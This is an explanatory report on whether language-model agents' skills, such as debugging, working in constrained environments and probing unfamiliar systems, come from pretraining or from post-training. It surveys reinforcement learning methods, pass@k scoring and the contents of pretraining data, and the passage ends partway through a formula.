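# Where agentic problem-solving skills in language models come from: pretraining versus post-training

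## How language models are trained and what counts as an agentic skill

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text and code, in the largest stage of training, called pretraining. Shorter stages then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Many models now also operate computers by issuing a command, receiving the result and choosing the next command. A model working in this way is an agent, and agentic skills are the abilities it needs to do that work well. Researchers disagree about which stage of training produces these skills.

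The disagreement matters in practice because the same skills let agents do security work with little human help. Some developers try to limit dangerous abilities by leaving certain material out of the pretraining data, which can work only to the extent that the abilities depend on that material. The answer also affects who can build a capable agent, since few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model but many can download a finished one and train it further. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, on top of 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. Frontier developers have since moved a growing share of their computing to the later stages of training.

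### What an agent does

Suppose a small Python program that adds up a shop's monthly sales has stopped working. An agent has to repair it on a machine that has no text editor, debugger or internet connection and cuts off terminal output after fifty lines. The agent first runs the program's tests, which return an error because the program cannot turn "1,204.50" into a number. The agent prints the lines around the fault, replaces one of them with a short command that removes the comma, and runs the tests again.

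*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of training for software agents, formalizes this loop. A task consists of a code repository, a written description of the problem and a test suite that checks the result. At step t, the model chooses an action a_t based on the description and the history of actions and observations so far. The environment returns an observation o_t, and both are added to the history. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations, with a label for success or failure.

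The model only produces text, so a program around it, called the scaffold, handles the tool calls. The scaffold gives the model a list of available tools, recognises a tool call in the output, runs it, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop stops when a reply contains no tool call. Lambert writes this procedure in about ten lines of code.

Three agentic skills matter most in this dispute, and each has a signature in observable behaviour.

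Debugging means running a test, reading the failure and revising the code in response. *daVinci-Dev* describes the usual workflow as locating the relevant files, reading them, editing, testing and revising, with steps repeated as needed. A model can produce correct code without debugging, for example by rewriting the sales program from scratch after each failure until a version passes.

Working in a constrained environment means reaching the goal when the usual tools are missing, access is limited or little of the output is visible. The agent in the example edits a file without an editor and gets round the fifty-line limit by saving the output and printing it in pieces. An agent without this skill tends to repeat a command that has just failed. In *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) saw something close to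 this in small models on simulated household and shopping tasks. Before training, the models put most of their probability on actions that changed little or nothing.

Examining an unfamiliar system means probing it, forming a hypothesis and testing it. Suppose the sales program reads a settings file with an undocumented entry, "mode = 3". The agent changes the 3 to a 2, runs the program on the same data and gets a lower total. It guesses that the entry controls refunds, then tries a file that contains only refunds. This last step tests the hypothesis because the result could prove it wrong.

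Benchmarks score such behaviour. SWE-bench Verified asks the agent to fix a real problem reported in an open-source Python project, then runs the project's tests on the fix. Human reviewers screened the problem reports. Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line tasks, 89 of them in version 2.0, and checks the state of the machine after the agent finishes. Capture-the-flag (CTF) benchmarks, the usual test of security skill, hide a string of text in a deliberately vulnerable system and count the task as solved when the agent produces the string.

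All these scores measure a model and its scaffold together. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) ran one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models in six scaffolds after the same fine-tuning. The model solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands and 42.1% in Codex. Comparing two models' scores therefore means little unless both ran in the same scaffold.

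### From predicting documents to imitating agents

In pretraining the model receives a document and, at each position, predicts the next token. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

loss = −Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)),

where x_i is the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the position adds 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the sum falls. According to Singhal and colleagues, developers usually pretrain on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, count every token in the loss, and include almost no records of agents at work.

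Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about the president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and years in office and stops. The base model already had the fact. It is harder to tell whether it also has the beginnings of agentic skill, because a skill such as debugging takes a series of actions and can't be demonstrated by recalling a single fact.

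Many developers now add a midtraining stage, which keeps the next-token loss but changes the training data. Singhal and colleagues midtrained on as many as 500 billion tokens in total, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, long enough to hold a whole repository or a long agent session. Most of the mixture was natural material from software projects, and a tenth was agent trajectories.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model trains on demonstrations, which for agents means trajectories that people or stronger models have produced. The loss is the same as before, but the learning rate is much lower. Lambert notes that the OLMo 2 models used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. A trajectory contains text from both the agent and the environment, and developers normally compute the loss only on the agent's text. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which fine-tuned a model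 on 30,395 demonstrations of tool use, sums the loss over the assistant's tokens alone. The tool outputs stay in the text, so the model conditions on them, but it isn't trained to predict them. Practitioners call this loss masking. In the sales example, the loss includes "run the tests" and the edit that follows, but not the error message between them.

The usual reason for masking tool responses, which excludes them from the training loss, is that a model trained to predict error messages may start to produce them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, warns that such a model invents tool output instead of calling the tool, while its loss keeps falling smoothly. Singhal and colleagues tested masking during midtraining, with identical fine-tuning afterwards. The model trained to predict tool responses solved 27.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.8% for the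 model trained with masking.

Masking also discards a useful training signal. To predict what a command will print, a model has to represent what the command does, and that knowledge helps it choose commands. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned two versions of each of two small Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal trajectories, in which the environment's replies made up about 45% of the tokens. One version masked the replies and the other gave them full weight. The two versions scored about the same on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after fine-tuning, but their scores differed after the same reinforcement learning. At 4 billion parameters, the version trained on replies solved 7.2% of tasks in a single attempt, against 5.6% for the masked version. At 8 billion, it did worse in a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks at least once in sixteen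 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

These gaps are small. The error bars cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, and the 8-billion-parameter result at sixteen attempts is within two standard errors of zero. The result also does not contradict NVIDIA's, which came from an earlier stage and involved no reinforcement learning. A side finding is more relevant to where skills come from. Ordinary masked fine-tuning made the models worse at predicting terminal output, so they already had some knowledge of what commands do, and training them to imitate actions removed part of it.

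### Learning from attempts, and why some must succeed

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task itself instead of learning from a demonstration. A grader scores the finished trajectory, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For the sales program, the reward could be 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The model receives this reward only once, at the end of the attempt, no matter how many commands it ran.

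A score of 1 means little by itself, since the task may be easy. Much current work therefore compares attempts with one another, through a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives an advantage:

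A = (r − mean) / std,

where r is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Take eight attempts at the repair, of which two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, in the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses, dividing by the number of attempts, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful attempts and lowers it for the other six, within limits on how far one update may go. Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so a pointless command in a successful repair gets the same push as the edit that fixed the fault. Only over many groups do the two come apart.

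Rare successes count for more. With one success in eight, the successful attempt gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38.

With no success at all, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. The group teaches nothing. Yang and colleagues stress that this zero is exact: the signal vanishes altogether, however much the eight failures differed from one another. (A group in which every attempt succeeds gives zero too, but there the model has less to learn.)

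If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, the chance that all K independent attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)^K. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that, with sixteen attempts per group, 18.5% of groups fail entirely when p is 0.1 and 2.8% when p is 0.2. By the same formula, more than 98% fail when p is 0.001. Small values of p are common on long tasks. Yang and colleagues consider a chain of H steps, where the model gets each step right with probability ε and therefore completes the chain with probability ε^H. For ten steps with ε = 0.5, that probability is 1 in 1,024, so a developer using groups of eight should expect to run about 128 groups before seeing the first success.

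*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which every attempt failed and found that it had a strong negative correlation with performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). This is only weak evidence that wasting those attempts causes the poor performance, since a weaker model will fail every attempt on more problems whatever the reason for its weakness.

RL with a pass-or-fail reward therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and that ability has to come from earlier in training. The model only has to succeed on some of the training tasks at first, because groups on easier tasks still produce updates, and these may help it solve harder ones. Developers can also give partial credit. When a group had no successes, Yang and colleagues rewarded steps that led to an observation new to that attempt, and their agents improved on both sets of tasks. But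 when they restarted failed attempts from where they had ended, the attempts that had explored more were only slightly more likely to succeed, and the difference was not statistically significant. The reward apparently works by making the model try more things. Researchers disagree about how far RL can improve a model beyond what it could do at the start.

Recent recipes combine these methods. Lambert describes one that several large developers adopted in 2026. They fine-tune a general model, train a set of specialists from it with more fine-tuning and extensive RL, and then distil the specialists into a single final model. Post-training in such a system includes a good deal of imitation as well as trial and error.

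### Counting rare successes

If occasional success matters this much, an average score is not enough, because it doesn't show how many problems a model can solve at least once. The standard alternative is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave this measure its usual form and introduced Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. After further training on correct standalone functions, Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 77.5% with at least one correct solution in a hundred attempts.

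Running exactly k attempts and checking for a success gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c that succeed, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Suppose the agent tries the repair 64 times and succeeds twice. Then pass@1 is 2/64, about 3%. For eight attempts the fraction reduces to (56 × 55)/(64 × 63), or 0.764, and pass@8 is about 24%. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 2/64)^8, gives 22%; Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

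Even when a model succeeds on only one attempt in thirty, a group of eight attempts has the same 24% chance of containing a success that RL can learn from.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the pass@k formula assumes independent attempts and that n must be reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's outputs are, rises with k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Two models compared at one fixed temperature may therefore not both be at their best. Pass@k also assumes that successful attempts can be recognised. A test suite can do that for the sales program, but a user with no tests could not pick the good repair out of eight. A score of zero does not prove that a model cannot solve a task, because a model with a true success rate of 1% will fail 64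 times in a row slightly more than half the time.

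## The three main positions and the argument they dispute

Researchers hold three main positions on where agentic skills come from. The teaching position is that post-training gives models new skills. The sharpening position is that pretraining supplies the skills and sets their limits, while RL makes them reliable. The composition position, which lies between these, is that pretraining gives a model the parts of a skill and later stages teach it to combine them. Researchers disagree partly because "comes from" has several meanings.

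### Three meanings of "comes from"

Someone who says that a skill comes from a training stage may mean that the skill first appears at that stage, that it would be missing without that stage, or that the information behind it entered the model then.

A single experiment can support a different answer for each meaning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems, so they knew what each stage contained. The problems came in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. In the pretraining data, problems in one setting had two to twenty operations, and any problems in the other had only two. RL then used problems of every length in both settings. The models learned to solve even twenty-operation problems in the less familiar setting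 if it had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it had made up 0.1% or none.

The ability to solve long problems in the less familiar setting appeared mainly during RL, but it depended on both stages, because RL failed without the earlier exposure in pretraining. Most of the information came from pretraining, which taught the models arithmetic, long chains of operations and the basics of both settings. RL added scores for the models' own attempts. The skill therefore came from RL, from both stages or mostly from pretraining, depending on whether "came from" refers to when the skill appeared, what it required or where most of the information was learned.

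Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, formalize the question of whether a skill would be missing without a stage. They define the effect of a stage as

τ = Y(1) − Y(0),

where Y(1) is the final model's performance and Y(0) is the performance it would have had if that stage's updates had not occurred. Developers observe only Y(1), so the method estimates the difference from the course of the training run, without retraining the model.

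These effects need not add up to the total. If a model solves 60% of tasks after pretraining and RL, but none when either is missing, each stage has an effect of 60 percentage points. It then makes little sense to ask what share of the skill each stage contributed.

### The argument that post-training must have taught the skills

The case for post-training often takes the form of an argument by elimination:

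1. Pretraining data contain almost no records of debugging, working in constrained environments or examining unfamiliar systems.
2. A model does not learn a skill from data that lack records of it.
3. So base models lack these skills.
4. Post-trained models have them.
5. So post-training taught them.

Singhal and colleagues' remark that pretraining includes almost no records of agents at work supports Premise 1. *daVinci-Dev* adds that public code shows what developers changed but not how they did it. A pull request, a proposed set of changes to a repository, does not record how the developer found the right files or how failed tests shaped the revisions. The best objection is that people leave similar records in other forms. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents agent tasks to base models in a format like a shell log, because such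 text is common in pretraining data.

*Premise 2.* A model may learn the parts of a skill from separate documents and then combine them. It can also learn something about the process behind finished work, since predicting a fix from a bug report requires roughly locating the fault.

*Step 3.* Qin and colleagues found that base models could complete some agentic tasks, with no change to their weights, after seeing the first steps of another model's attempt. One model did so at a low rate before its training had included any trajectories. Step 3 follows from the first two premises, so if a base model has the skills, at least one of those premises is false. If the model was midtrained on trajectories, though, premise 1 may be the false one.

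*Premise 4.* Few people dispute this, though some of the apparent skill may belong to the scaffold.

*Step 5.* A behaviour may have been too rare to notice before post-training. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that better performance alone cannot show that a model has gained a new capability.

The argument also depends on what it means to "have" a skill, and that meaning must stay the same throughout. If it means using the skill reliably, many base models lack it, but the conclusion is only that post-training made the skill reliable, which supporters of the sharpening position accept. If it means being able to use the skill at all, the conclusion is much stronger, but step 3 is doubtful.

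### The case for teaching

Pretraining never lets a model act and see the result. According to *daVinci-Dev*, models trained on finished work "must learn to orchestrate complete workflows and respond to execution feedback during post-training".

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, explain why this might matter more for agents than for models that solve maths problems in a single reply. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must search for the director's name, then use it in a second search. A model that searches only once per attempt cannot make up for the missing second search by trying again. Zhai and colleagues report that RL enabled their agent to answer some questions of this kind that the starting model never answered in 64 attempts, and conclude that in these settings "RL meaningfully teaches new capabilities".

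Both sources hold the teaching position with qualifications. Zhai and colleagues also find that RL worked by favouring strategies the starting model already used, and that most of the improvement was in how the agent used the information it retrieved. *daVinci-Dev* recommends midtraining partly because post-training alone may not be able to teach some abilities.

### The case for sharpening

An early version of this position appeared in *LIMA*, a 2023 paper on fine-tuning. It proposed that models learn almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches them a style of response. Lambert rejects the idea that post-training is so superficial, but in his 2025 Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he still describes it as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model".

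Lambert's main argument is that RL needs too little data to be the likely source of a model's abilities. Developers once tried to teach models maths with millions of worked solutions, but RL on a few thousand problems now gives much better results. Such a small amount of data seems more likely to bring out an ability than to create it. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and safer to assume that the pretraining data included it.

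The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues, which found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts. Smaller experiments show more directly how RL depends on earlier training. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), researchers pretrained models with 150 million parameters on two collections of maths solutions written in different styles. During RL, the models soon used one style almost exclusively. When the researchers doubled the other collection in pretraining, the models settled on that style instead, and accuracy fell.

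Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a model learned before RL. They wrote arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stood for numbers, and fine-tuned three versions of a small Qwen model on different solutions. One version learned to work forwards from the start of a problem, one backwards from the end, and one both ways. All three scored about 80% on short problems. The researchers then trained each version with RL on longer problems. The version with both strategies learned which to use for each type of problem and scored at least 95%, while the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%.

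No new strategy appeared, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL refines existing patterns but does not "induce entirely new behaviors". Their experiment is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the two strategies RL relied on came from 2,048 fine-tuning examples, and fine-tuning is part of post-training.

The sharpening position also holds that pretraining limits what later training can achieve. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports three measures that each ranked ten base models in roughly the same order as their SWE-bench Verified scores after post-training. Singhal and colleagues tried other measures, but these did not predict post-training results well enough to guide their choices. Even a perfect ranking would not show that pretraining supplied the skills, because post-training might teach every model about the same amount and leave the order unchanged.

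### The case for composition

In the broken sales program, the agent runs tests, prints lines and replaces text. Public code and documentation contain many examples of each operation. The agent's skill lies in using the last result to choose the next operation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that agents that use tools learn individual calls more easily than they learn to coordinate them into a workflow. It recommends RL on tasks with several steps, because practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while practice on individual skills helped less with combinations.

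Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. They first taught a model to predict what simple functions do to a string of text. They then used RL to teach it to predict the result of applying one function after another, including in combinations it had not seen. The model then handled longer chains than any in its RL training. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these results. In a blog version, Yuan and colleagues add that RL on single functions improved those skills but did not teach the model to combine them.

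Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which they could check every step a model took. They pretrained a model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". RL rewarded only correctly formatted solutions with the right final letter. During RL, the model began to replace "bae" with "a" in a single step, which combines the two rules. It learned many such shortcuts and reused them on new problems. The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, but after RL it could solve problems in those groups within 16.

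Pretraining still mattered, because the shortcuts emerged only when the model had learned during pretraining to link individual rules into longer procedures. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' summary, the base model supplies "weak procedural ingredients" and RL builds them into reliable strategies.

The hardest problems were hard because their step-by-step solutions did not fit within a 256-token limit. The pretrained model had already learned the individual rules and might have solved more of these problems with a higher limit. RL taught it a shorter method, which is useful to an agent that can run only a limited number of commands, but some researchers would not call that a new ability.

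The same uncertainty affects the dispute between composition and sharpening. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw a model get better at chaining steps, but they count this as an improvement to an existing strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues count a learned combination as a new skill. Experiments can show whether the starting model could already produce the combination in a practical number of attempts, but they cannot settle which label is right.

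### Who gets credit for the gain, and was the ability already there?

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that "major capability gains are coming from ramping RL compute". This claim is about which stage produced the gains, and it leaves open whether the abilities were latent in the base model. Lambert likewise credits post-training with most of the recent improvements that users notice, but describes it as elicitation. He compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team starts the year with, and post-training to the adjustments during the season, which produce most of the improvement. His team raised the average score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 while leaving most of pretraining unchanged.

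Li and Liu show mathematically how a large gain can come from an ability that was already there. RL often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then the ideal result of training is

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model repairs the sales program once in a thousand attempts, a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the success rate rises to about 96%. RL produced the whole gain, but the model could already make the repair. If the model had started at one success in a billion, the same calculation would give only about one in 45,000. In practice, RL would probably never find a success to reward.

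A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so whether it could possibly produce a response is too weak a test of whether it already has an ability. Li and Liu instead consider the set of responses a model can produce within a practical budget, which they call its accessible support. Elicitation makes responses within that set more likely, while creation enlarges the set. They single out tasks that require a long series of unlikely steps, such as extended tool use. Repeated sampling may never complete such a series, but search, rewards for intermediate steps or feedback from an environment may help the model do so. On this account, RL can help create abilities, but the fact that a model was trained with RL does not show that it gained new ones.

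One can therefore credit RL with most of the recent jumps in specific abilities and still think that it draws on capacity models already had. On this view, models have a great deal of unused capacity, and the main bottleneck is a shortage of training environments and of starter demonstrations that help a model achieve its first successes. However, "unused capacity" could mean either a skill that the model occasionally shows or only the room to learn one. If a model needs demonstrations before it can succeed at all, the skill was not yet within its practical reach.

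### Questions that evidence can answer

The positions make different predictions about the following questions:

- Do pretraining data contain records of people testing, failing and revising, or almost entirely finished work? Researchers can search the data and count. Many such records would undermine the first premise of the argument for teaching.
- Can a base model complete agentic tasks before it has trained on any trajectories? Regular success would count against the teaching position. Success at single steps but not at whole tasks would favour composition.
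- What happens when developers add trajectories during midtraining and keep post-training the same? A large gain would show that the simple choice between pretraining and post-training leaves out an important stage.
- How much later training does a model need? If a few examples are enough for many different tasks, the skills were probably close to the surface. A need for large and varied datasets would suggest teaching.
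- After RL, can a model solve tasks that its starting version could not solve in any feasible number of attempts? The sharpening position predicts that it rarely can, while the other two predict that it can on at least some tasks.
- Does training on ordinary software work improve performance on security tasks? If it does, models may not need much security training to become capable at security work.
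- If developers remove material from pretraining, does the ability disappear, and how much later training restores it? An ability that returns cheaply did not depend heavily on the missing material.

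## What pretraining data contain: finished work and records of the process

The argument that post-training must have taught agentic skills assumes that pretraining data contain almost no records of agentic work and that a model cannot learn the skills without them. The first assumption was roughly true of complete agent trajectories until recently, but the web holds many partial records. The second assumption is weaker, although the best evidence against it comes from simple mathematics rather than from agents.

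### Why complete records are rare

Singhal and colleagues write that pretraining corpora contain almost no agent interactions, citing NVIDIA's own corpus as the example but giving no count. They also explain why even the most similar naturally occurring records are mostly left out of pretraining. Whole repositories, commit histories (the saved changes to a project, in order) and build logs often run to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than a typical pretraining sequence holds. Datasets have also usually stored code as individual files, so a model may read the sales program and its settings file far apart, with no sign that one depends on the other. Agent trajectories pose a further problem because pretraining normally has no loss masking.

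Some datasets keep each repository's files together. BigCode, an open research project, did this for its programming model StarCoder 2, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). But the files were in random order, and the model's pretraining sequences were only 4,000 tokens long, so each could hold only a small part of a large repository.

A longer context window cannot recover steps that were never recorded, such as the search that led to a pull request. *daVinci-Dev* describes this as a mismatch between static training data and agents' interactive work, and adds that the data usually omit failed checks and error messages even when they preserve the order of the work.

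The same project's researchers tried to rebuild workflows from millions of pull requests, and their attempt shows how much of the process those records leave out. They presented the files that each change modified as the files the developer had found, so the rebuilt workflows omit any file that the developer opened and rejected. Some commit messages contained only "fix" or "update", so a language model had to write fuller explanations. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of systems that repair software, likewise separates historical artifacts, such as past fixes, from traces of how a developer or agent searched, edited and tested.

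### What partial records keep

People also leave records of work in progress, and each kind of record keeps a different part of an agent's loop.

| Record | What it keeps | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull request | The problem, the reviewers' comments and the final change | The search for the right files, and the test output |
| Commit history | The order of the changes | The reasons for them, and anything the developer never saved |
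| Issue thread | The symptom, pasted errors, and guesses in the order people made them | Most of the commands run between messages |
| Question-and-answer page | An error and a fix that worked | The order of the attempts |
| Notebook (text, code and output in one file) | Code followed by its result | Failed steps that the author deleted |
| Build log | The machine's response in full | The decision that followed |
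| Terminal recording | Commands and responses in order | The goal, the reasoning and the state of the machine |
| Incident report | The symptoms, the investigation and the cause | Raw output and many false leads |
| Written CTF solution | The route to the hidden string, often with commands | The routes that failed |

Some of these records are plentiful. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected about 177 million issue and pull-request threads from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before removing those without a suitable licence. They kept each comment as first posted, so a wrong first guess remains in the data even if its author later edited it. They also included logs going back to 2004 from the chat network for Ubuntu, a version of Linux. In a support conversation there, one person may suggest a command while another runs it and reports the result.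 This is close to an agent's loop divided between two people.

StarCoder 2's largest training set had 913 billion tokens, of which 775 billion were source code. Pull requests, issues, Stack Overflow pages and notebooks with their outputs made up about 56 billion, or 6%, which is nine times the size of the set's Wikipedia portion. A later programming model, described in *Every Sample Matters* (2025), also trained on pull requests, using 1.1 million of them, or 8 billion tokens. Build logs are scarcer. Singhal and colleagues gathered logs because pull requests lack the machine's response, but their logs came to 6.5 billion tokens, compared with 217 billion tokens of pull requests and linked issues.

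Storage formats and filters remove some of the surviving records of the process. *StarCoder* (2023) describes how the model's developers stored each commit as the old code, the message and the new code, without the steps in between. For StarCoder 2, they reduced about 300 million pull requests to 3.3 million. They dropped those that reviewers had not approved or merged, which removed most rejected attempts, and many others for reasons such as licensing. They cut the middle out of long issue comments, where people often paste logs. They also discarded most plain-text files, keeping those with names such as "readme" or "notes", a rule that would exclude most saved program output.

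Question-and-answer pages also lose the order of events. Kandpal and colleagues arranged answers as StackExchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, does, with the accepted answer first and the rest sorted by votes. A model therefore often reads the successful fix before the attempts that preceded it. The pages are still rich in practical detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using them as a starting point for terminal training because they cover "the long tail of flags, quoting mistakes, and environment quirks". It included only community posts with an accepted answer, which excludes the problems that nobody solved.

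Terminal recordings come closest to a full trajectory. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu et al., 2026) collected 80,870 of them from asciinema, a site where developers share their sessions. The recordings contained typos and retries but no explicit statement of the developer's goal, and most of those that passed the filters were planned demonstrations "rather than messy debugging sessions". Chu and colleagues wanted clear tasks for a benchmark, so they removed sessions that only explored, for example by repeatedly listing directories and printing files, which is also how an agent starts to examine an unfamiliar machine. The supply of recordings is also small. A dataset of public asciinema recordings in *Neural Computers* (2026) runs to about 1,100 hours, roughly half a year of full-time work for one person.

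For security, the most relevant records are incident reports and written CTF solutions, which developers have also used to create synthetic trajectories. People write these reports and solutions after they know the answer, so they tend to present a cleaner path than the one they took. Neither StarCoder 2's developers nor Kandpal and colleagues list such documents as a separate source, so their share of the data is unclear.

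*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an audit of ordinary web text. Xu and colleagues used a classifier to look for multi-step procedures in about 250,000 random passages from Ultra-FineWeb, a large web corpus. About 14% contained one, under a definition broad enough to include instructions for claiming a hospital reimbursement. When they turned such passages into trajectories, a language model had to invent the tools' replies, because the passages described steps without the observations an agent would use to choose between them. *MidTool* (2026) similarly reports that many web pages, PDFs and code files describe tools and workflows without recording anyone's use of them.

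### Whether missing records mean missing skills

One way to test the second claim is to add the missing process to a model's training data and measure how much the model improves. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained several versions of Llama 3 8B on 20 billion further tokens. In one version, 12% of the training data was source code from a pool of about 300,000 repositories. In another, the same share was simulated histories of how an agent might have built those repositories, with plans, file reading and file writing. On a test of separate agentic skills, such as planning a fix and locating a fault, the average score was only 1.1 points higher with the histories (30.1) than with the source code (29.0).

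This result provides little evidence about debugging. The simulated agent never ran a test or recovered from a mistake, because Zeng and colleagues replaced each file it wrote with the real one. A larger model wrote the histories, so part of the small gain may come from that model's knowledge rather than from the record of a process.

A different approach is to start with something a model can do and look for the documents that taught it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions.

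The direct way to measure influence would be to retrain the model without the document, which is far too expensive to repeat millions of times. Ruis and colleagues approximated the effect with

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, and f is the log-probability of the answer. H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. The product −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted for slightly more in training, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely.

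For factual questions, the models often relied on documents that stated the answer. Among the 500 most influential documents for each question, Ruis and colleagues found the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For maths questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though some of the answers and intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the sample. The documents that most influenced the maths answers tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, they included code and textbook explanations that compute (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to others with different numbers.

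StackExchange pages appeared about ten times as often as chance would predict among the documents that most increased the likelihood of correct reasoning. They were also over-represented among the documents that most reduced it, so the finding shows that such pages matter but not that they always help.

These results count against the strict form of the second claim, because the models needed examples of the method, not a record of the particular problem they were solving. But a slope calculation always has the same steps, whereas debugging requires choosing the next step after each result. The shared influence also held only within one type of maths problem, so it does not show that models combine methods from unrelated documents. Ruis and colleagues examined a small sample of the pretraining data and ignored the influence of fine-tuning. They consider it unlikely, but possible, that rare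 documents outside the sample mattered more.

Later work supports a broader kind of transfer. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models that first trained on abstract sequences produced by simple algorithms, with no ordinary language, later learned better from standard text, code and maths. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), different kinds of sequence strengthened different reasoning abilities. Both papers use "procedural" to mean that an algorithm generated the data, while Ruis and colleagues use it for text that demonstrates a method. Records of trial and error may still have their own value. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), an influence study of fine-tuning data, found that performance in maths and code consistently improved with worked solutions that explored alternatives.

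### How a model could combine separate records

Because an agent chooses its actions one at a time, the probability that it takes a given series of actions is a product of separate predictions:

p(a₁ | q) × p(a₂ | q, a₁, o₁) × p(a₃ | q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂) × …

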